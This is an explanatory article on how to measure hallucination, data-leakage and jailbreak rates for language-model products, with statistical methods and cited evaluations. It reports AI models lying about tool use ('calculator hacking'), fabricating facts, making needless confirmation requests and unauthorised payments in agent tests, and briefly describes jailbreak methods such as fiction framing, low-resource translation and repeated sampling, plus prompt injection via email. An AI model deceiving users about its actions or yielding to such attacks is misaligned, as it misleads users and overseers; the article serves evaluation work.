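# Measuring hallucination, data leakage and jailbreak rates before releasing a language model product

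## The three failures and what a failure rate measures

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. Companies build products on these models, such as search assistants, coding tools and support chats on shop websites. These products may state falsehoods as fact (hallucination), disclose data to people who should not have it (data leakage), or give way when a user tries to defeat their safeguards (jailbreak). A curated demonstration set, a few dozen hand-picked inputs that a product handles well, shows that the product can work, but developers have to measure a failure rate to learn how often it fails.

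The running example is an invented airline's support assistant, which can read the airline's help pages on baggage, refunds and fare rules, and look up customers' bookings. It handles 200,000 conversations a month, so a failure in one conversation out of a thousand means 200 bad conversations a month.

### Hallucination, leakage and jailbreak

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the source material given to the system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that the customer could travel first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The airline's policy page excluded claims after travel, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Air Canada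 did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the case is an example of the failure but does not show that a language model caused it.

Whether a reply is true and whether its source supports it are separate questions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the input. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains an older pair of terms, in which text is intrinsic if it contradicts the source document and extrinsic if it adds something that nobody can check against the source. Suppose the invented airline's help page still gives last year's baggage allowance. If the assistant repeats it, the reply is faithful but false. If the assistant instead gives the current allowance, which appears on none of the pages it retrieved,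 the reply is true but unsupported. A reviewer with only the help pages would pass the outdated figure and fail the correct one, while a reviewer with only the current tariff would do the reverse. The broad definition counts both replies as hallucinations. The choice of definition therefore affects what a benchmark (a standard test set) measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

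Data leakage is the disclosure of training data, or of private data the system can read, to someone who should not receive it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), has a near equivalent in its glossary, "privacy compromise", which covers a model's training data and the documents a product looks up while answering. But the glossary deals with attacks, and data can also leak without one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which use tools such as email and databases to carry out multi-step tasks, on twelve routine, non-hostile jobs. In one job, the agent books a flight using the customer's passport number, date of birth and card number, then adds the trip to a calendar that other people can see. If the passport number ends up in the calendar entry, data has leaked although every request was innocent. An attacker can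 also seek the same data by posing as a passenger's spouse, or by planting an instruction in an email that the agent will read, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. One request in a common research set asks for a letter to someone's employer full of false accusations. A model that refuses the plain request may comply when an attacker puts it inside a layered science-fiction story. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares this attack method with seven others. An attacker using the airline's system would more likely want a phishing email in the company's house style.

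These failures call for different tests because they come from different kinds of users. Hallucinations arise mostly in ordinary use, so a tester can measure them with a sample of ordinary conversations. Jailbreaks come from people who are trying to get past the safeguards. A random sample of a thousand airline conversations may contain no attempts, and the count would then be zero however weak the safeguards were. The tester therefore has to supply adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone writes or searches for in order to make the system fail. Attackers also reword and retry, and they need only one success, so the tester wants to know how much effort a success takes as well as how often one occurs. Leakage requires both kinds of test, and a good result on one is only weak evidence of a good result on the other.

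### The whole system is the unit under test

The airline will release a system rather than a model alone. The system includes the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), the retrieved documents, the tools and the filters. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write a response as $R = L(P; \phi)$, where $P$ is the prompt and $\phi$ is the settings, including the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs. Changing $\phi$ changes the system under test, even if the model stays the same.

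The effect of a safeguard can be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document reporting its tests of the model, gives results for the same models with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI set the tasks in realistic workplace software and deliberately made them treacherous. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data disclosure, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the same policy reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so a developer cannot assume that a safeguard will help a new model as much as it helped an earlier one.

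Testing the model alone tends to overstate failures that another part of the product would have caught, and it can understate leakage. OpenAI ran its Astra jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, and describes the results as covering one layer of its defences. For an earlier model, OpenAI likewise expects fewer policy violations in real use than the model-only figures in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggest. A model that isn't connected to the airline's booking tool has no bookings to disclose, so it would pass any test for leaking them, but the risk appears as soon as the airline connects the tool.

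### Four choices behind every rate

A failure rate is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the system fails, according to a stated grader. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a published jailbreak success rate only estimates an underlying quantity, which is undefined until the tester specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals are in scope, under what conditions the attack runs and how to combine repeated attempts. For all three failures, the tester needs to specify the input distribution, the grader, what to count and the number of attempts. Until then, a figure such as "2% hallucination" has no definite meaning.

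A failure rate depends on the input distribution, which is the range of inputs a system receives and how often each kind occurs. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on harassment in two ways. On a set of difficult conversations, built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, 17.8% of outputs broke the policy. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would break it. The first rate is roughly 300 times the second. Some of the gap may come from differences in labelling, but most of it surely comes from the inputs. The difficult set is good for comparing models, but only the representative set can be used to estimate how often users will meet the problem.

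The grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Graders make errors that distort a rate, but they can also apply different standards. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time under a rule that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% of the time under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was.

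A failure rate also depends on whether you count claims, replies, conversations or users. One user may have many conversations, each with several replies, and each reply may contain several claims. OpenAI reports that, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. The newer model makes more claims per reply, so each reply has more chances to contain an error. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering older models, slightly fewer of o3's claims are incorrect than GPT-4o's (12.7% against 12.9%), but slightly more of its replies contain at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%).

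Leakage tests show a wider gap. One of the models that Baek and colleagues tested passed 84.6% of the individual safety checks on six of the scenarios, but only 36.5% of its runs (19 of 52) passed every check that applied. The choice of denominator also matters, because an agent that gives up before sending an email cannot leak anything in it. The researchers therefore left checks on unsent emails out of the safety score and reported how many they had left out.

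The airline might run each of last month's conversations through the complete assistant once and have a reviewer check the answers against the current tariff. The failure rate would then be the share of conversations in which the reviewer finds at least one false statement about fares. This definition is long, but someone else could use it to repeat the measurement.

### One input, many answers

The number of attempts matters because language models usually sample their output. At each step the program draws the next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list, so the same input can yield a refusal on one attempt and full compliance on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the probability that a fixed input produces a given behaviour in a single response, which they call the elicitation probability. For a failure, this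 is the per-input failure probability, $p$. They found that many inputs have a small but nonzero $p$, including jailbreak attempts that mostly end in refusal.

One good answer shows only that $p$ is below 1. Ten good answers to the same input are better evidence, but $p$ could still be sizeable. Testers express this uncertainty as an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

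The chance of at least one failure over repeated attempts follows in three steps. A single attempt avoids failure with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent and $p$ stays fixed, the probabilities multiply, and all $n$ attempts avoid failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. In every other case there is at least one failure, so

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

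If $p$ = 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 90 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. Each attempt still has a 1% chance of failure, so the increase comes only from the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with the same 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They chose 392 because of a published comparison between two attacks, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 89% rate, an attack succeeded on a request if the best of 392 answers passed the grader, while the 31% rate was based on a single answer per request. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

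Simply repeating a harmful request can jailbreak real models, at least small and old ones. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B fifty undisguised harmful requests. With one answer per request, their model-based grader found no successes. With 100 answers per request, at an ordinary temperature, it found at least one success for half of the requests, though an informal check by hand gave a share nearer 42%. Researchers call this figure ASR@N, or attack success rate at N attempts, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

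The formula doesn't hold if an attacker learns from each refusal, because the attempts are then not independent and $p$ may rise as the attack improves. A subtler problem arises when a system's average failure rate is used as $p$. Imagine two systems that each fail on 1% of harmful requests at the first attempt. The first has $p$ = 1% for every request. The second always fails on one request in a hundred and never fails on the rest. After 90 attempts at each request, the first system has failed at least once on about 60% of them, and the second still on 1%. A single-attempt test gives the same result for both, even though an attacker who can retry would succeed on far more requests against the first.

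For ordinary traffic, the airline can use the average failure rate as $p$ if each conversation is an independent draw from the input distribution. If the assistant discloses a stranger's booking in one conversation out of 100,000, the airline should expect two such leaks in a month of 200,000 conversations, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

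## What a small hand-picked test set can and cannot show

Suppose the airline's assistant correctly handles all 40 conversations in a demonstration set that the developers picked by hand. As evidence of a low failure rate, the set has two weaknesses. With only 40 conversations, luck could hide a high failure rate, and the conversations may be easier than the ones customers will bring. Adding more hand-picked conversations would help only with the first weakness. The effect of size is easiest to see if we assume, generously, that the developers drew the 40 at random from real traffic.

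### What forty clean results rule out

Let $p$ now be the failure rate over all traffic. The chance that $n$ independent conversations all pass is $(1-p)^n$, just as for repeated attempts at one input. An assistant that fails in one conversation out of 20 would get through a 40-conversation demonstration without a failure about 13% of the time ($0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$).

The upper confidence bound comes from running this backwards. How high could $p$ be before a clean result became surprising? By convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time, so the bound solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

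$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If 40 conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 7.2%, or about 14,400 failures a month at 200,000 conversations a month. The assistant may well fail far less often, or never, but 40 clean results cannot rule out a rate that high.

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p_{\max} \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They found that published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel were compatible with risks from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

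| Conversations tested, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Failures a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 19,000 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 14,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 200 |

Cutting the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many tests with no failures, so failures much rarer than one per test set require other methods.

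For 0 failures out of 40, a statistics program may give an upper limit of 8.8% rather than 7.2%. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the true rate cannot be below it, so the upper limit carries 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains. The 8.8% comes from the same formula with 0.025 in place of 0.05. Either figure is fine if the tester states which one it is.

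### Error bars when failures are few

The interval that most testers learn first fails badly here. It takes the observed failure rate $\hat{p}$ and adds and subtracts a margin:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}.$$

The margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. This approximation works poorly when a small test set produces few failures. With no failures in 40 tests, the estimated failure rate $\hat{p}$ is zero, so the margin is also zero, and the tester would report a failure rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. With one failure in 40, the interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%, even though a failure rate cannot be negative.

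Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this interval on fewer than a few hundred test items. They simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true scores drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and the interval misses most often near the ends of that range, where a product fit for release ought to be. If the true failure rate is 1%, a sample of 100 contains no failures 37% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true rate.

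Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and standard software computes both. The Wilson interval contains every value of $p$ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from $p$ instead of $\hat{p}$. For no failures in 40 the upper limit is 8.8%, and for one failure in 40 the interval runs from 0.4% to 12.9%. The exact interval, also known as Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial probabilities directly and gives 0.06% to 13.2% for one failure. It guarantees at least the stated confidence but is usually wider than necessary. The choice between them hardly matters for a developer, but it is important to avoid the interval that calculates the standard error from $\hat{p}$, because it has zero width when there are no failures in 40.

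All these formulas assume that the items are independent, and hand-written sets often break that assumption. A developer may write five questions and then make eight versions of each with different cities and dates. If the assistant passes either all eight versions of a question or none of them, the set provides five independent observations rather than 40, and the upper bound on the failure rate when there are no failures is 45%.

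*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how drawing school maths problems from fewer templates affected the scores of a small open model. Across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, so the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

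A standard formula from survey sampling accounts for most of this. With $m$ items from each source, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for the maths templates. With ten variants per template the factor is 7.7, and 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. For programming tasks that come from the same software project, $\rho$ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects were worth about 26 tasks drawn at random.

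So the airline can't use somebody else's $\rho$. It also can't estimate $\rho$ well from its own test set if the set has only five sources, because five sources give little information about how much sources differ. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped questions also gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets. Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions or systems and widens the interval to match, which brought the share of intervals containing the true single-attempt score back to between 93% and 98%.

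### A fixed set of questions and the questions it stands for

Testers sometimes run a small set many times to learn more from it. Whether this helps depends on which kind of accuracy they want to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the particular questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions.

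Suppose the airline runs each of its 40 questions 100 times, and the assistant always fails on two of them and never on the others. The failure rate on those 40 questions is 5%, and a further hundred runs would barely change the estimate. But for estimating the failure rate on similar questions, the 4,000 runs count as only 40 observations with 2 failures, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.4% to 16.5%.

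In symbols, let question $i$ have a per-input failure probability $p_i$, and run each of $n$ questions $K$ times. The variance of the measured failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}$$

if the questions are fixed, and

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nK}$$

if they are a random draw from a larger population. Here $\sigma_p^2$ measures how much the failure probability differs between questions, and the bar denotes an average over the population. More runs shrink the whole of the first expression but only the second term of the other. The remaining term, $\sigma_p^2/n$, falls only when the tester adds questions.

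Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could then truthfully report that its model beat a rival on these questions, but a buyer would have no good reason to expect the same result on new questions of the same kind. The common method of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt{n}$ gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy, but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which narrows the error bars for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

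Generalized accuracy still refers only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the airline's developers picked the 40 questions, even correctly calculated error bars show the uncertainty in accuracy on questions those developers would pick, not on questions customers would ask.

### Why a larger curated set does not cure selection

The zero-failure bound assumes that any failure would have been counted. Suppose the developers write 50 questions, see the assistant fail on ten and demonstrate only the other 40. The demonstration then has no failures, whatever the failure rate is. The formula would give a bound of 7.2%, although the assistant failed on 20% of the questions they wrote. If they write 500 questions and keep the 400 that work, the bound drops to 0.7%, while the failure rate on all the questions is still 20%.

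Few teams select so crudely, but milder selection has the same effect. Developers write test questions in full sentences, ask one thing at a time and choose topics that the help pages cover. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a product that looks for passwords and access keys left in code. The model was supposed to judge one flagged piece of text, but it might instead judge a neighbouring one with a more suspicious name and give a plausible explanation. A test set with only one candidate in each example would never show this failure.

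Some invented numbers for the airline show what happens as a set of this kind grows. Say 80% of customers ask plain questions, on which the assistant fails 0.1% of the time. The other 20% have missed connections, group bookings or a refund that somebody has already half paid, and there it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.08\%,$$

or about 4,200 conversations a month. Now suppose the developers test only plain questions. With 30 of them they will probably see no failures, and the upper bound of 9.5% happens to include the true rate. With 3,000 they can expect about three failures and a Wilson interval of 0.03% to 0.29%, whose top is roughly a seventh of the true rate. The larger set gives a worse answer because it removes the uncertainty that was protecting the smaller one. In terms of expected squared error, 3,000 plain questions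 are no better than a random sample of about 52 conversations, and a million would do no better.

This has happened in real surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations among US adults. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. In April, it had been no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was about 4 points off by May. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated and less likely to respond, and the Facebook survey's weighting did not correct for education.

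Bradley and colleagues use an identity that separates the causes of such an error:

$$\text{error} = \rho_{Y,R} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y.$$

$N$ is the size of the population, $n$ is the number of responses and $\sigma_Y$ is the spread of the quantity in the population. The first factor, $\rho_{Y,R}$, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it, and is unrelated to Qiu's $\rho$. Random sampling keeps this correlation close to zero. Without random sampling, the correlation can be far from zero, and a larger $n$ then reduces the error substantially only when the sample is close to the whole population. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on polling for the 2024 US presidential election, adds that the error measured in standard errors grows as $\sqrt{n}$ if the correlation and the sampled fraction stay the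 same. A test set of 3,000 airline questions is a tiny part of a year's traffic, so the only practical way to reduce the error is to change how the questions are chosen, for instance by replaying real conversations.

### Testing and tuning on the same questions

Even a well-drawn test set becomes biased if developers use it to improve the product. If they try 20 versions of the system prompt on the same 40 questions, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%, each version has a 13% chance of showing no failures. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version showed no failures would be about 94%. Versions of a prompt tend to fail on the same questions, so the real chance is lower, but still above 13%. The developers will keep a version that shows no failures and mistake it for an improvement.

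Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and measured it on maths and law questions. They used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for eleven open models. When they chose the best candidate and reported its score on the same questions, that score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference score. These figures probably overstate the role of luck, because the reference is a nearly equally weighted mix of all the shortlisted candidates, and a winner that really was better than the rest would also exceed it.

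For a cleaner comparison, the winner in the same experiments was picked on one part of the questions and scored on the rest, which lowered the average score by 0.2 to 1.8 points. One model, Yi-1.5, scored 19.6% on maths with the default prompt and appeared to score 21.4% with the winning prompt. On questions not used to choose it, the winning prompt scored 19.8%, so nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared. An effect of a point or two won't make a bad product look good, but it can easily change whether a team ships a new prompt. Zhang and colleagues found many cases in which the inflated score pointed to the wrong choice.

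The airline can avoid the problem by freezing the product and then drawing questions that nobody has used for tuning. If the developers change the prompt after looking at the failures, they have used those questions for tuning and need new ones for the next test.

### Two launches

Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 with an advertisement containing a hand-picked example. A user asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's suggestions was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023) reported that another telescope had done so in 2004. The example shows that Bard could state a falsehood and that Google failed to catch it when checking its own advertisement. Even a hand-picked test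 set therefore needs a grader who verifies the answers.

Google's Bard demonstration doesn't establish a failure rate, because one bad answer in a handful is compatible with almost any rate. It also isn't evidence that Google mistook a demonstration for a test. Bard was still weeks from public release, and a company spokesperson told Fortune that Google was starting a programme of outside testing that week (Bove, 2023, *A robot's $100 billion error*).

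Meta's Galactica is a more instructive case because its makers had measured the weakness. In November 2022, Meta advertised this language model for science as able to summarise research papers and write encyclopedia articles. Meta took down the public demo after three days, when readers objected to plausible but false output, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. The model's own paper, *Galactica* (2022), reports a truthfulness test of 817 multiple-choice questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. The largest version got 26% right, ahead of two rival models at 21% and 19%. The paper also called the model's absolute performance low and described a way of verifying output as critical for production use.

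The launch therefore shows that a developer can publish both a poor result and a lead over competitors and still misjudge how people will react to the product, not that a small test set deceived Meta. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and that the company had probably misjudged expectations. She also said that it hallucinated less than other models. The examples that critics objected to cannot settle whether it did, because people circulated them for being bad, which makes them a hand-picked set too, biased against the model.

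### What small sets are good for

A small hand-picked test set can prove that a fault exists. If the assistant tells even one customer that a non-refundable ticket is refundable, the fault needs fixing, and no statistics are needed to justify that. Forty correct answers, however, are only weak evidence that the fault is absent. Hand-picking questions helps to find faults, because an experienced agent who writes the 40 hardest refund questions will learn more in an afternoon than from 40 random conversations about baggage.

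Small fixed sets also suit regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends collecting 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, running them whenever the configuration of a coding agent changes, and using the results to decide whether to accept the change. If a change breaks 10% of inputs, a suite of 40 representative tasks has a 98.5% chance of including at least one of them. If it breaks 1%, the chance is only 33%, so the suite will miss most breakages that small. Using the same questions for both versions helps because a question that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one, and the shared difficulty cancels out.

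Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend biased data on similar grounds in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to Bradley and colleagues. They argue that the Facebook survey performed well for its intended goals, mainly comparisons between places, groups and dates, and that the identity above applies only to estimating a figure for the whole population. Bradley and colleagues answer that the error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 in May, which would also distort comparisons over time. They disagree about whether the bias stays constant, which also determines how far developers can trust a regression suite. If developers fix only the failures the suite detects, its bias will change, because the pass rate will rise faster than the quality of the product.

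GitHub reran its test set after every meaningful change, altered one major thing at a time, and recorded the versions of the prompt, model and data. False alarms on the set fell by 95%, while the share of real secrets the system caught stayed within a limit set beforehand. GitHub treated these results as enough evidence to begin a controlled trial with real users, but not as a forecast of what the trial would find.

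## Testing on inputs that match real use

The airline's assistant is already in use, so its records contain plenty of real inputs to test on. If the developers want to replace its model with a newer one, they can take a random sample of last month's conversations, have the new model answer them, and count the failures before any customer sees a reply.

OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened in real use.

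### From old conversations to a forecast

The tester first draws user messages at random from recent traffic. For each message, the tester keeps the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discards everything after it. Suppose a customer asked about baggage, got an answer, and then asked whether a pushchair counts as hand luggage. If the tester draws the pushchair question, the prefix contains both questions and the old model's answer to the first.

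The candidate model then writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The tester adds any important ones to the list, chooses a fixed grader for each item, and measures how often each occurs to get the forecast rates. If the company releases the model, it runs the same graders on live traffic and checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

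Because the test samples messages rather than conversations, a refund dispute with 20 customer messages is 20 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with only one. The airline therefore gets a failure rate per reply, not per conversation. The simulation also replaces only one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones, so the test would not show if the new model's manner made customers argue more. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

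To estimate how rare a new fault its GPT-5.4 audit could find, the team assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A fault with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption behind it has had only one real test. GPT-5.1 had introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The team later audited a simulation of that release and found the behaviour. Because this fault was fairly common, finding it is only weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer or subtler ones.

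### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tools, and forecast the behaviour of each of the three later models from its predecessor's traffic. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final predictions after the release but before looking at the results. The data excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their chats to improve models, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of the traffic.

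OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts taken only from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. That test covers nine categories of disallowed content. When the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Part of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses for the difficult prompts. No model failed on any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of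 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. When the real rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9 of 14, neither much better than chance.

A much cheaper forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 results, the team registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this baseline. It didn't ($p$ = 0.66). For a forecast rate $q$ and $K$ failures among $N$ sampled replies, the score in each category was

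$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln q+(N-K)\ln(1-q)\right],$$

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average over all 20 was slightly worse. Six of the forecasts, three good and three bad, show how this happened.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
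|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve and that calculator hacking would nearly vanish, but both became more common. A few common behaviours dominate the average. It would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts were excluded, and the simulation would have done far worse if lies about tools were excluded. An earlier version of the analysis contained a copying error that put GPT-5.2's fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it raised the $p$-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

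Simulation was more accurate than assuming the old rates still held in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because assuming no change works well where rates change little. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be, and simulation can sometimes reveal a coming change, which last year's rates never can. For the airline, a predicted rise in some failure would be a good reason to read the replies behind the prediction. A predicted fall deserves less trust, because calculator hacking occurred about 21 times as often as forecast.

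### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because the old prefixes differ from what users send to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in real use. Then

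$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}.$$

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right is the environment error, because the model and the traffic are the same and any gap comes from the replay. The other factor is the prefix error, because only the source of the prefixes changes. The two errors can cancel. If the replay halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will match the real rate only by luck.

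The largest errors came mostly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking forecast. The team suspects the main cause was that the tests and the live product used different software to generate replies, a mismatch it has since fixed.

The airline can measure environment error before it tests any new model. It replays last month's conversations through the current assistant and compares the failure rate with the real rate from that month. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, something in the replay is wrong, perhaps a missing help page or a booking lookup that returns nothing. OpenAI ran this check for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5. The simulated rates were off by a median factor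 of 1.5, and several of the differences were too large to be noise. OpenAI then ran both the old and new models through the simulation, because comparing them there removes some of the error they share. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the pipeline since making them. A team that wants to learn from its forecasts has to keep the old pipeline working until the live results arrive.

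Prefix error grows as usage drifts. In OpenAI's data, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. The best period to sample depends on the business. The airline will learn little about a December of cancelled flights from October's conversations, and it may do better to replay last December's.

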